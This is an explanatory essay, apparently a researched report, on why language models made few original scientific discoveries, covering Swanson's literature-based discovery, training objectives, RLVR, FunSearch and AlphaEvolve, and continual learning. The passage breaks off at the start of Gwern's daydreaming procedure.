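A wrong idea can fit even good data. Kepler's law about the length of a planet's year rested on data from only six planets. Johann Bode later promoted a pattern in the planets' distances from the sun that rested on equally little data, and it correctly predicted where astronomers would find Uranus and the dwarf planet Ceres. But Neptune, discovered later, was nowhere near the predicted distance. Tao regards Bode's pattern as a numerical fluke. Systems that can test millions of patterns will find many more flukes like it.

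Tao said AI had made generating ideas almost effortless, and that journals were already struggling with the number of AI-written submissions. Patel asked how anyone would spot an important new concept among so many papers. In the 1940s, for example, engineers at Bell Labs wrote many papers about sending signals over wires, and one of them introduced the bit, a unit of information that became important in many other fields. Tao answered that recognizing such a concept mostly takes time, because its worth depends partly on what people later do with it.

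Accuracy isn't a reliable guide to a new theory's worth either. Copernicus's Sun-centered model predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's, which astronomers had been correcting for more than a thousand years. A training reward for accurate predictions would have favored Ptolemy's model until Kepler replaced Copernicus's circles with ellipses. Tao doubted that reinforcement learning could ever teach models to judge a new theory's worth the way it teaches them to solve narrower problems.

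### Concepts that take a century to prove their worth

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026, Grant Sanderson traced group theory past Abel and Galois to Joseph-Louis Lagrange, who worked about fifty years before Abel. Lagrange wanted to know why formulas exist for equations of the third and fourth degree. He saw that a fourth-degree equation can be reduced to a third-degree one because the expression *ab* + *cd* takes only three different values when its four letters are swapped in every possible way. The same method would solve fifth-degree equations if some expression in five letters took only three or four values, but no such expression exists. Lagrange therefore did not solve any new equations, but he had found the right question, which was how the roots of an equation behave when they are swapped.

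Few people at the time had reason to value this. Most mathematicians were more interested in physics, where groups became important only in the twentieth century, when Murray Gell-Mann used them to predict quarks. Sanderson wondered whether training could reward short explanations that predict a lot, since good concepts often compress what people know. Such a reward might have favored Galois's work over a long proof with no new ideas, but Sanderson didn't think it would be easy to measure. Patel pointed out that people somehow recognize such concepts, and expected AI to learn to do so too.

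The best reason for that optimism is that models have learned to predict outcomes wherever researchers gave them enough recorded ones, whether benchmark results, citations or journal tiers. Most research resembles the work in those records, so a model trained on them could already help a laboratory decide what to try first. The records are weakest for ideas that nobody pursued and for concepts whose value took decades to appear, such as those of Galois, which a model trained on the judgments of mathematicians in the 1830s would have learned to reject.

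Developers could instead train models on old cases whose outcomes historians now know. But there are few cases as important as group theory, and a modern algebra textbook in a model's training data would already show that Galois was right.

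## Early 2025: The claim of zero discoveries and the comparison with people

In February 2025 the AI researcher Cole Wyeth made an unusually strong version of the claim that language models had discovered nothing. Wyeth wrote that they had never proved a theorem anyone cared about and had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science", despite apparently having memorized more than any person could. Abram Demski, another AI researcher, thought this might be wrong and asked readers of the web forum LessWrong for counterexamples. The insights had to help with a scientific or mathematical project and not already be available elsewhere.

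Demski had heard a rumor of one possible discovery and asked whether anyone could confirm it. In the story, a chemist who couldn't get one step of a synthesis to work searched the internet for a while and then asked a language model. The model gave a plausible explanation of the problem and suggested a change to the setup, which fixed it. The suggestion seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed the model had copied it from somewhere, but further searching turned up no source. Even if the story is true, a source may exist that was hard to find.

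Another example came from the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who had asked OpenAI's o1-pro how to keep T cells, the immune cells that attack cancer, from becoming exhausted inside a tumor. He told the model which laboratory tissue to use, listed types of solution to consider and suggested drawing on battle royale video games. One idea it produced was that existing therapies may exhaust T cells by stimulating them too often. Unutmaz was amazed, but others in the thread asked whether the idea had worked in a laboratory. They had similar doubts about a hypothesis from Google's co-scientist system. One of them said that a researcher who gives a model enough hints and gets ten answers back will find one that sounds right.

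Mathematical examples are easier to judge, and Wyeth was willing to count a proof of any open conjecture that nobody had invented just for the purpose. One reader proposed FunSearch, a 2023 Google DeepMind system in which a language model wrote millions of short programs and an evolutionary search kept building on the best ones. A few of these programs constructed a cap set (a collection of points with no three on a line) with 512 points in eight dimensions, which was a new result on a problem mathematicians already cared about. A skeptic replied that the language model was only one component of a larger search, and that DeepMind couldn't just keep running the system to get more theorems. The first objection is weak, since scientists also get credit for what they find with a computer search.

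Participants also disagreed about a paper by the mathematicians Ghrist, Gould and Lopez. A model had suggested an interesting conjecture and found a clearer proof of it than the one the mathematicians already had. But the mathematicians had picked that proof out of many bad ones, and their results may not have been new. One participant thought the model deserved part of the credit because it had done work that normally happens inside one person's head. The participant warned that if people credit humans with everything until a model can do the whole job, the first discovery by a model alone will look like a sudden jump. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) predicted that such disputes would continue and identified mathematics as the most likely field for a first clear case.

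Another participant thought that single examples missed the point, because even a random-word generator will eventually produce an insight. For this participant, the better test was whether a model could produce and recognize insights on its own at least as often as human scientists do. The participant thought it couldn't, because otherwise scientists would already be working very differently. Demski answered that a single example would matter because Wyeth had claimed that no model had ever produced an insight.

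One confirmed example would refute Wyeth's claim, and FunSearch comes close. The rate of discovery is the better measure of what models can contribute, but using it requires an estimate of how often people make such discoveries, which nobody in the thread offered. Readers later added more mathematical results to the thread. Wyeth became much less skeptical about AI progress in general and in early 2026 conceded a bet about it.

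### Happy, hapless and perhaps

The human rate came up again in April 2025, when Patel put the 2023 question to Scott Alexander and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Alexander answered that "humans also can't do this". English speakers know the words *happy*, *hapless*, *happen* and *perhaps*, yet hardly anyone notices that they are related until they read in an etymological dictionary that all four come from an old root meaning something like luck. The link then seems obvious, but people can't simply trust that feeling, because many words that look related aren't.

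Patel agreed that nobody can see every consequence of what they know, but said that people do make discoveries by working out some of them. He gave the example of David Anthony, the archaeologist who wrote *The Horse, the Wheel, and Language*. Languages from India to Europe have words for *wheel* and *cart* that descend from the same ancestral words. Wheels were invented only about 6,000 years ago, so the speakers of the ancestral language must have lived after that, and some group must have spread the language across both regions. About a decade after the book, Patel said, geneticists found evidence of such a group, the Yamnaya.

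Alexander replied that Anthony was a genius who had thought about the subject for years, and at some point probably came across a few Indian and European words together and saw the connection. He hadn't found it by having all the words in memory. Alexander suspected that people mostly make discoveries by applying good heuristics, or rules of thumb, to one thing after another until something works. These heuristics are so good that most ideas that reach a person's conscious mind could at least be true. Alexander compared this to a chess program, which can't examine every sequence of moves and needs some way to pick the promising ones. A model would need equally good heuristics, or a scaffold that supplied them. Kokotajlo added that nobody had trained models to make such connections.

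Both examples are weaker than they appear. Most English speakers have no reason to think about where *perhaps* comes from, and the linguists who did look found the answer. The example shows only that people miss links they aren't looking for, as does a model asked to summarize a document. Anthony was working on a question that scholars had argued about for generations. Linguists had recognized by the end of the eighteenth century that these languages were related. If a well-known puzzle took specialists that long, a moderately intelligent person with a good memory might not have solved it quickly.

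### What happened when someone looked for missing links

Patel's other example, magnesium for migraine, comes from the best-documented attempt by people to find such links deliberately. Don Swanson of the University of Chicago began publishing these links in 1986. Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, calls the results remarkable because Swanson was a mathematician and information scientist, not a physician. Swanson called what he was looking for "undiscovered public knowledge", and his work grew into the field of literature-based discovery.

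Swanson's method starts with two groups of articles, one reporting that A affects B and the other that B affects C. Anyone who read both groups could infer that A might affect C. To find out whether somebody already had, Swanson checked whether the groups had any articles in common, whether either group cited the other, and whether later articles cited them together. If he found none of these connections, the link between A and C had probably never been published. A literature search can't rule out that somebody had thought of it without publishing it.

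Swanson's first case began with C, Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the fingers and toes turn white and then blue as their blood flow drops. According to *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later search tool, Swanson read about Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells, which suggested B. He then searched for articles about these blood properties whose titles didn't mention Raynaud's, and found that fish oil in the diet makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* lists another link, which is that fish oil makes platelets, the cell fragments that form clots, less likely to clump. There were about 2,000 articles on Raynaud's and 1,000 on fish oil, and the two groups had developed separately.

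*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah, 1989) reports a trial of the idea on 32 patients, who randomly received either twelve fish-oil capsules a day or olive oil, without knowing which. Fish oil helped, and *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) counts the link as a successful prediction. But it did not lead to an established treatment. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* (Wren, 2004) reports a search that found only five papers on fish oil and Raynaud's. Three were about searching the literature, one was the 1989 trial, and one found no significant effect in patients whose Raynaud's came with a rare blood-vessel disease. EBSCO's *Natural treatments for Raynaud's phenomenon* still calls the evidence for such supplements preliminary, and says it applies mainly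 to people who have Raynaud's without another illness.

In 1988 Swanson published eleven indirect links between migraine and magnesium deficiency. One is spreading depression, a slow wave of reduced electrical activity that moves across the surface of the brain. Magnesium can inhibit these waves, and researchers suspected that the waves play a part in migraine. Another is epilepsy, which researchers had associated with migraine and had studied in magnesium-deficient rats. By 1996 more than twelve research groups had reported either low magnesium in migraine patients or improvement when patients took magnesium. That count includes only favorable reports, so it doesn't show how many groups looked and found nothing.

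Magnesium wasn't an entirely new treatment for migraine, however. In *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* (2011), Swanson describes two doctors who had already tried it. One wrote six sentences about it in a 1967 book on magnesium. The other, H. Vosgerau, reported in 1973 that injections had quickly stopped migraine attacks in ten patients. Other articles cited his report only twice in the next fifteen years. Swanson mentioned it in 1988, along with two other neglected papers, and over the following decade about 57 articles cited one of the three. All but two also cited Swanson. He guessed that doctors had ignored Vosgerau because nobody could explain how magnesium would work, and that the eleven indirect links made the treatment believable.

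The migraine link would have failed Demski's test. If a model had suggested magnesium in 1988, a skeptic could have found Vosgerau's article and concluded that the model had merely reproduced it. Yet Swanson's paper was valuable because it got a dozen groups to study something that medicine had overlooked. Requiring an insight to be absent from everything in print avoids giving a model credit for copying. But it also rules out finding a forgotten result and explaining why it deserves attention, one of the most useful things a system that has read everything could do.

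### How rare such successes were

Swanson and the physician-scientist Neil Smalheiser counted seven examples from their first ten years:

| Link | Year | What had followed by 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Fish oil and Raynaud's | 1986 | A clinical trial found a benefit |
| Magnesium deficiency and migraine | 1988 | More than 12 groups reported supporting results |
| Arginine and somatomedin C, a growth-related hormone | 1990 | Medical researchers proposed a clinical trial |
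| Dietary magnesium and neurologic disease | 1994 | Swanson and Smalheiser had recommended further study |
| Indomethacin and Alzheimer's | 1995 | They had warned neuroscientists of a possible harm |
| Estrogen and Alzheimer's | 1995 | They had suggested mechanisms for a known association |
| Phospholipases, a group of enzymes, and sleep | 1996 | They had proposed experiments |

So patients' results supported two of the seven, and in the two Alzheimer's cases researchers already knew of the main association. Swanson and Smalheiser also relied on a program, Arrowsmith, rather than memory. It searched a database of 8 million medical records and listed the words that appeared in titles from both groups of articles, after removing about 5,000 uninformative words. A person then had to decide which of the remaining words might stand for a real biological pathway. Swanson and Smalheiser wrote that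 this takes a high level of expertise and that they saw serious obstacles to automating it.

The number of possible links explains why. Using a standard list of medical terms, Swanson counted 9,284 diseases and 32,726 substances, which form more than 300 million pairs. In a small unfinished test, he searched articles published before 1988 for 846 random pairs and found nothing for 789 of them. Some of these may be undiscovered treatments, but almost all are surely unrelated.

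Indirect links don't narrow the choice much. Wren built a network from 12.9 million medical records, connecting any two terms that appeared in the same record. Because common terms such as "blood" are connected to so much else, nearly everything is indirectly linked to nearly everything else. Wren therefore scored each direct connection by

P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)),

where P is the share of records that mention a term or a pair of terms. If A and B each appear in 10% of records, they should appear together in 1% by chance. If they actually appear together in 3%, the score is 3. An indirect link from A to C through B can't be stronger than its weaker half, so Wren took the lower of the two scores for each B and averaged over all the Bs.

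In Wren's rankings of everything connected to each disease, fish oil came 1,512th for Raynaud's and magnesium came 458th for migraine. Counting shared terms did somewhat better, placing them 1,025th and 166th. Some of the higher-ranked entries were links that doctors already knew about, not rival hypotheses. But someone who ran a trial on each new idea in order would have run out of money long before reaching fish oil. Swanson needed judgment to pick out fish oil, and the tests of research taste suggest that neither people nor untrained models have much judgment when they can't see results.

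There were also few successes partly because few people tried. Spasser (1997), in *The enacted fate of undiscovered public knowledge*, traced who had cited Swanson's ideas and found that they had received significant attention in library and information science. According to *EpiphaNet*, biomedical researchers made little use of the methods. Medicine may therefore contain many more links like the one between magnesium and migraine that neither people nor machines have looked for.

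### Choosing a fair comparison

The discovery record of an early 2025 model doesn't look bad next to that of one ordinary scientist. Most scientists never connect two distant fields in a way that leads to a treatment, and nobody concludes that they lack a basic ability. But an ordinary scientist has read only a tiny part of the literature, so this comparison leaves out the model's much broader knowledge, which is what made Patel ask the question.

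Patel had in mind a person of moderate intelligence who had memorized nearly everything. Swanson is about the closest historical example. He had no medical degree, but he could search millions of records, and each step of his reasoning about fish oil was simple enough for a student to follow. This supports Patel's intuition that wide reading and ordinary logic can produce a discovery. But Swanson also had to choose a disease, look for links deliberately, throw out the bad ones and continue for years. A fair test would give a model the same assignment, the same database and a comparable amount of effort, rather than ask a chatbot for a cure or wait for it to mention one.

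The remaining option is to compare discoveries per hour of work, as the commenter who cared about the rate would presumably want. If Swanson and Smalheiser had done nothing else for ten years, at 2,000 hours a year each, they would have worked 40,000 hours, or about 5,700 per hypothesis and 20,000 for each one that patients' results supported. These are crude upper limits, and the real figures are probably much lower. A thousand questions to a model, with ten minutes of work on each, take about 170 hours. A model reads far faster than a person, so the hours aren't equivalent, but finding nothing in 170 hours is weak evidence that a model can't make this kind of discovery.

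By 2025, people had used models for far more than 40,000 hours, though hardly any of that time went into searching for overlooked medical links. Counting the hours models spent on cover letters would be as unfair as counting the hours doctors spend on paperwork. But Patel's point was partly that a person who knew this much would notice things while doing something else. Every conversation is relevant to that claim, and the models' record was poor.

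The comparison with people undermines one part of the 2023 question, the assumption that even a moderately intelligent person would notice the cure. Vosgerau's article was in the medical literature for fifteen years with the answer in its title, and almost nobody followed it up. Breeders had been selecting animals for thousands of years before Darwin and Wallace proposed that something similar happens in nature. People evidently find it hard to notice links that later seem obvious, so the absence of such discoveries in a model's first few years was less surprising than Patel thought.

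But the usual reason people miss these links doesn't apply to models. Swanson and Smalheiser blame specialization. As science grows, researchers divide into fields of manageable size, and the people who read about Raynaud's don't read about fish oil, whereas a language model has trained on both. If unread articles were the whole problem, models should have started finding links like Swanson's once they had trained on the medical literature. Alexander's example of *happy* and *perhaps* better supports the baseline argument, because English speakers know the words and still don't connect them. It suggests that people and models both miss connections because nothing prompts them to compare the right two things, a problem that more reading won't fix.

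Human failure to notice unexpected links also doesn't explain why models did so badly on problems that people had already posed. Mathematicians prove new theorems every year after reading a small fraction of what a model has read. In 2023 models could rarely do the same, even when someone gave them the exact statement to prove. But mathematicians usually learn to prove theorems by spending years attempting problems, getting them wrong and finding out why, as well as by reading proofs. The models of 2023 mostly lacked that kind of preparation.

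## 2025 to early 2026: From imitating text to being scored on results

Neither pretraining nor preference training rewarded the models of 2023 for being right about something nobody had written down. If that was the main reason they made few original discoveries, training that does reward this should produce more of them.

Suppose a collection of medical text from 1985, the year before Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, contains the words "Patients with Raynaud's may benefit from" 1,000 times. The next words are "warm gloves" 700 times and "nifedipine", a drug that widens blood vessels, 300 times. A network gets the lowest average penalty by giving these continuations probabilities of 70% and 30%. If it moves 5% of its probability to "fish oil", taken proportionally from the other two, its penalty rises by −ln(0.95), or about 0.05, on each occurrence. Training therefore pushes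 the 5% back towards zero. It would do the same for "sawdust", because the penalty depends only on what the text contains, whether or not it is true.

But training has only made "fish oil" unlikely after those words. The network may still store what fish oil does to blood, and might suggest it when asked for ten untested treatments. So the training objective is a better explanation for why models don't mention such links unprompted than for why they couldn't produce them when asked.

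Training on human preferences can narrow a model's answers further. Suppose a model gives a conventional answer and an unusual one equally often, and raters prefer the conventional one 60% of the time. If training only maximized the predicted preference, the model would learn to always give the conventional answer. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the model as it was before this training. In the standard version, the odds of the conventional answer grow by a factor of (0.6/0.4)^(1/β), where β is the weight of that penalty. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 58, so the model gives the unusual answer less than 2% of the time, although raters preferred it in 40% of comparisons. Raters in 1985 would also have had little reason to reward a suggestion of fish oil, since they couldn't have known whether it worked.

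### Was the model trained to do it?

In the April 2025 interview with Patel, Daniel Kokotajlo turned this into a general test, which was to ask, whenever a model can't do something, whether its training environment trained it to do that. He thought the answer was often no, and that this was often a good explanation. Patel objected that companies should have a reason to train for discoveries, since they seem extremely valuable. Kokotajlo replied that a training environment for new scientific discoveries would be "really gnarly" to set up, and Patel answered that this might be a reason to expect slower progress.

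The test can explain almost any failure after the fact, and models do many things that nobody specifically trained them to do. It is more useful for making predictions. If models fail for lack of practice, they should improve soon after someone finds a way to let them practice, and should improve much less on tasks they can't practice.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, had made a more pessimistic argument in *The Einstein AI model* in March 2025. Wolf had been a straight-A student who could predict exam questions, but was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher who couldn't invent anything that wasn't already in a book. He thinks models have the same weakness. Developers test them on hard questions with known answers and train them to be compliant assistants, so the models fill in gaps between things people already know, which Wolf calls "manifold filling".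 He argues that a breakthrough requires someone to ask a new question or doubt what every textbook says. His examples include CRISPR, which biologists knew as a bacterial immune system before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed editing genes with it, and Copernicus, who put the Sun at the center despite what he had been taught.

This argument applies better to new concepts than to the connections Patel had asked for. Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's filled a gap between published facts. If models were good at filling such gaps, they should have found many similar links by 2025, so manifold filling can't explain why they hadn't. Copernicus also didn't contradict everything in print, since Aristarchus had proposed a Sun-centered system in the third century BC.

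Wolf expected AI to do well at problems that people pose. In a postscript to the essay, Wolf predicts that models will soon find at least one formal proof that people consider much more elegant than those of the best mathematicians. To Wolf, this would still be a straight-A student's answer, like Move 37, a celebrated move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. An Einstein-level breakthrough would be equivalent to inventing a game as good as Go. Proofs of open conjectures therefore don't refute Wolf. A better test, which the essay suggests, is whether a model starts asking the right questions about a recent discovery it hasn't read about.

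The blogger Andy Masley makes a similar distinction between new knowledge and new concepts. A model can easily produce new knowledge in the literal sense. For example, Claude worked out for Masley that renovating Union Station in Washington would cost about as much as half a billion pieces of avocado toast, which presumably nobody had known. New concepts are harder because training rewards a model for keeping to the concepts people already use. Masley finds it hard to imagine a model inventing negative numbers if nothing in its training text had hinted at them.

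### How a model can surpass the people it imitates

A model trained to imitate people can outperform them. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a chess model on the games of players rated 1000, and it reached a rating of 1500. Suppose that in some position 40% of weak players find the best move, and 10% make each of six different mistakes. A model that chooses moves at the same rates also finds the best move 40% of the time, but a model that always plays the most popular move finds it every time.

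Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this effect denoising. They invented a world of fictional people and places and had simulated experts write about it. A model trained on the writing of 100 experts, who each had only 20% of the facts right, got over 80% right because the experts made different mistakes. A model can also benefit when experts share misconceptions, as long as they write mostly about what they know, because it then learns each subject mainly from its specialists. With enough experts, accuracy came close to 100% even when each knew just 1% of the facts.

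In both cases, at least one expert already had the right answer. Abreu and colleagues also asked two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, that no single expert could answer because the facts belonged to different specialties. A small Llama model got 34% right without writing out the steps and over 60% with a chain of thought. A shortcut based on which words occur together got 20%. The model's score rose steadily as the training text included more examples of combined facts.

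So imitation could make a model better than any one doctor at existing medicine, but it gives much less reason to expect new medicine. Denoising may even hinder discovery, because it treats an answer that only one expert in a hundred gives as a mistake. Such an answer usually is a mistake, but Vosgerau's magnesium injections for migraine would have looked like one too. Zhang and colleagues claim only that errors cancel out, not that the model reasons in a new way. Abreu and colleagues also say that their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills.

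### Rewarding the answer instead of the wording

RLVR, which developers were using widely by 2025, trains a model on its own attempts at problems instead of on existing text. Suppose a textbook adds up the first 100 odd numbers by pairing 1 with 199, 3 with 197 and so on, which makes fifty pairs that each add up to 200. Pretraining on that page penalizes the model for giving probability to any other method. In RLVR, the model writes several solutions. One uses the pairs. Another uses the pattern that 1, 1 + 3 and 1 + 3 + 5 are 1², 2² and 3² to get a sum of 100². A third contains a mistake. The checker tests only whether the answer is 10,000, so training makes both correct methods more likely, including the one that isn't in the book.

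Somebody already knew that the answer was 10,000, so this training doesn't produce discoveries by itself. It gives the model practice at finding its own method for reaching an answer, which may help on problems that nobody has solved.

Evolutionary search can look for new results directly, because its checker measures how good a solution is and doesn't need to know the best one. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe how FunSearch, the Google DeepMind system behind the 512-point cap set, does this:

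1. A person writes a scoring program and a simple starting program, and marks the part to improve.
2. FunSearch picks two of the better programs so far and shows them to a language model, the lower-scoring one first.
3. The model writes a new version.
4. A computer runs the new version, discards it if it fails or breaks the rules, and otherwise stores it with its score.
5. The loop starts again from the enlarged collection.

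The programs evolve in separate groups so one early success doesn't take over the search. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the worse half of the groups and restarts each with the best program from one of the remaining groups.

In the eight-dimensional cap set problem, each point is a list of eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2, which gives 6,561 points. The model wrote only a function that assigned each point a priority. A fixed program then added points in order of priority and skipped any that would complete a line. The search started from a function that gave every point the same priority. Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512 points.

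The largest cap sets grow roughly like Cⁿ in n dimensions, and nobody knows C exactly. FunSearch also raised the lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program and noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically. They restricted the search to symmetric solutions, which raised the bound to 2.2202, the largest improvement in 20 years. The upper bound is still 2.756.

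FunSearch found a rule for a practical problem, packing items into as few bins as possible as they arrive. In a test with 100,000 items, the rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while the better of two standard rules used 3.79% more. The new rule avoids leaving small gaps that later items are unlikely to fill.

These results don't show a model using its broad knowledge. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think the model drew little on the context of the problem, and describe it as a source of varied programs with occasionally interesting ideas. They sampled about a million programs from a fast model and found that the exact choice of model mattered little. The results seem to come mostly from the scoring and selection.

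### AlphaEvolve

DeepMind's successor system, AlphaEvolve, came out in May 2025. It rewrites whole files of up to hundreds of lines, needs thousands of samples instead of millions, and does benefit from stronger language models. Its best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers) that takes 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. The textbook method takes 64, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that one set of changes behind AlphaEvolve's matrix results took 15 successive mutations. The system's white paper, *AlphaEvolve*, lists improvements to 14 matrix multiplication algorithms.

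In November, a group that included Terence Tao tested AlphaEvolve more fully, on 67 problems (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*). It matched the best known solution on most of them and improved on it for several, but on some it fell short. Human experts using older methods could probably have matched some of the improvements. AlphaEvolve's advantage was that it could work through many problems, with an average of only a few hours of preparation for each.

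For most problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for a solution, and scored each program by the best solution it found in a fixed time, such as 100 seconds. One slow call to a language model could then produce a program that searched through millions of candidates with little computation. On one simple problem, beating the published record cost a few dollars with the cheapest model. Using only the strongest models sometimes worked worse than mixing in weaker ones, possibly because the weaker ones added variety.

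AlphaEvolve can also look for a general pattern. The finite field Kakeya problem is to find how small a set of points can be if it contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a general construction, and a second Google system, Deep Think, proved that it works. A third, AlphaProof, then wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two other constructions led Tao to write new papers.

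People still had to choose the problems and decide how to score the answers. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, describes experts spending many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that steered it towards valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes struggled when the score didn't improve smoothly as solutions got better.

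### Sharing knowledge and creating it

*Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (2026), describes this change of method as a change in what models are for. Knowledge-sharing models learned from human judgment, so they can give a lawyer the answer a doctor would give but rarely go beyond what experts know. Once a model has given the expert's answer, asking again adds little. Knowledge-creating models learn from results in the world, and using billions of tokens on a single problem can be worthwhile if the solution is widely useful. Cunningham adds that earlier discovery systems such as AlphaFold were specialized, whereas AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover (which continues training a model while it works on one problem) adapt quickly to any problem whose solutions can be scored.

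FunSearch used a language model that had learned only from existing text and code, and the model's weights stayed fixed throughout the search. In Cunningham's terms it was a knowledge-sharing model, but it helped create knowledge once researchers attached a scoring program. Cunningham's distinction between sharing and creating knowledge therefore fits whole systems better than the models inside them.

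### Does RLVR add ability?

If RLVR only makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already produce, pretraining still limits what the model can discover. The main evidence for this view comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem on 2% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts.

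The RLVR models did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9% at 128 attempts. In another training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. Lucky guesses don't explain this, because Yue and colleagues read the original model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest school problems it had solved and found at least one sound chain of thought for 24. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning did widen the range of problems it could solve.

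*OMEGA* (2025) found a similar limit. Models trained on separate mathematical skills usually failed when a problem required combining two of them, and their accuracy stayed near zero when a problem required a new strategy.

Later experiments suggest that models learn to combine skills if they practice combining them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model simple functions that transform text strings, then used reinforcement learning to train it on combinations of them. It could then handle combinations it hadn't seen, including longer ones. Next-token training on the same data did not have this effect, which is good evidence for the training-objective explanation. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on an arithmetic puzzle could solve larger puzzles and use solution structures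 that hadn't come up in training. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved, even with far more attempts.

The results of reinforcement learning still depend on what the model has learned beforehand. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning took a model from two-part problems to chains of three to five parts, but only if the model had first seen some worked two-part examples. Without them it made no progress, even though it had each skill separately. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points to a likely reason: if the model never solves a problem, it has no successful attempt to learn from. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) objects that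 experiments reporting new abilities typically guide the model towards known kinds of solution.

Several of the newer results are also less decisive than they sound. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested models with a search tool on 100 questions that required one search to build on another. With 64 attempts at each question, the original model solved 77 and the one trained by reinforcement learning solved 81, gaining five and losing one. That difference could be luck, because each model also solved three problems that the other missed in mathematics, which the training didn't cover. The evidence is stronger that reinforcement learning beat imitation of expert searches when both models were trained on the same questions. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitating model missed, and missed only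 one that the imitating model solved. *KARL* (2026), also on search agents, reports that training moved 37.2% of unsolved tasks to partly solved and that no solved task became unsolved. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its evidence that reinforcement learning adds nothing new "decisive", but the drop it found at 64 attempts was one problem out of 30.

Even if RLVR only makes models more reliable, that could be enough for new discoveries. Suppose a proof takes 200 steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time. It would need more than a billion attempts, on average, to complete the proof once. At 99% per step, it would need seven or eight. A test with 256 attempts at each step would show that the original model could do every step, but only the more reliable model would be likely to find the whole proof in a realistic number of attempts.

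### Where practice is possible

If models mainly lacked practice against a checker, discoveries should come first where checking is fast and inexpensive. FunSearch used about a million samples. Running a one-minute test on each would take less than five days on 150 processors, while a $1,000 laboratory test on each would cost a billion dollars. Even for the few thousand samples that AlphaEvolve needs, such tests would cost millions.

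Mathematical constructions and faster programs should therefore come first, because a computer can score them. Proofs should come soon after. FunSearch couldn't search for proofs, because a proof is either right or wrong and a near miss earns no score, but RLVR can use a yes-or-no check. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* notes that any AI method for mathematical discovery needs either a proof that a computer can check or an expert who can check the result. Medical discoveries should come later, and new concepts later still, because their value may take decades to become clear.

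The explanation also predicts that models will remain poor at making connections nobody asked for, even as they solve harder problems that people give them, until someone finds a way to reward such connections in training. It would be less plausible if models began making many good connections of this kind without that training, or if new drugs arrived well before new theorems.

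## Mid-2025 onwards: Memory, continued learning and time to think

RLVR gives a model practice before its release. After that its weights stay fixed, so it can work on a problem for a week and be no better at the next one. In mid-2025 two writers argued that this seriously limits what models can do.

Patel (2025) spent perhaps a hundred hours building tools to edit transcripts and pick podcast clips, and rated the models five out of ten at such tasks. A human editor might start at that level too, but would improve by noticing what the audience likes. Patel compared using a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student plays once, makes a mistake and leaves, and the next has to play from written notes about what went wrong, so none of them would learn the instrument.

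Models did improve within a session. When Patel rewrote a bad paragraph and criticized the draft, the model's suggestions for the next paragraph got better. That progress was lost when the session ended, and summaries saved only part of it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often reversed an improvement it had worked out with Patel because the summary of their session left out the reason for it. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work on the job as well as a person does.

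Two replies under Patel's post disagreed with him. One of the writers of the forecast *AI 2027* put the date for even odds at the end of 2028. Ryan Greenblatt, who later ran the two-hop tests, thought people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning could also do. Models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but Greenblatt saw these as differences of degree. He also thought models were usually held back by something other than their inability to learn on the job. In programming, they couldn't match a person who had three hours, which is too little time for such learning to matter much.

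### The daydreaming loop

In *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern Branwen started from Patel's 2023 question and suggested that language models lack two abilities. The first is lasting learning. Gwern knows of no one with anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories, who produced a major new idea. This is weak evidence, because both the condition and major new ideas are rare.

The second is thinking in the background. People have ideas about things they weren't working on, sometimes things they hadn't thought about for years, whereas a model computes only when someone gives it a task. Gwern doesn't claim to know how the brain does this, but offers a procedure that might work for a model:

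1. A program draws two concepts at random from a store of facts.
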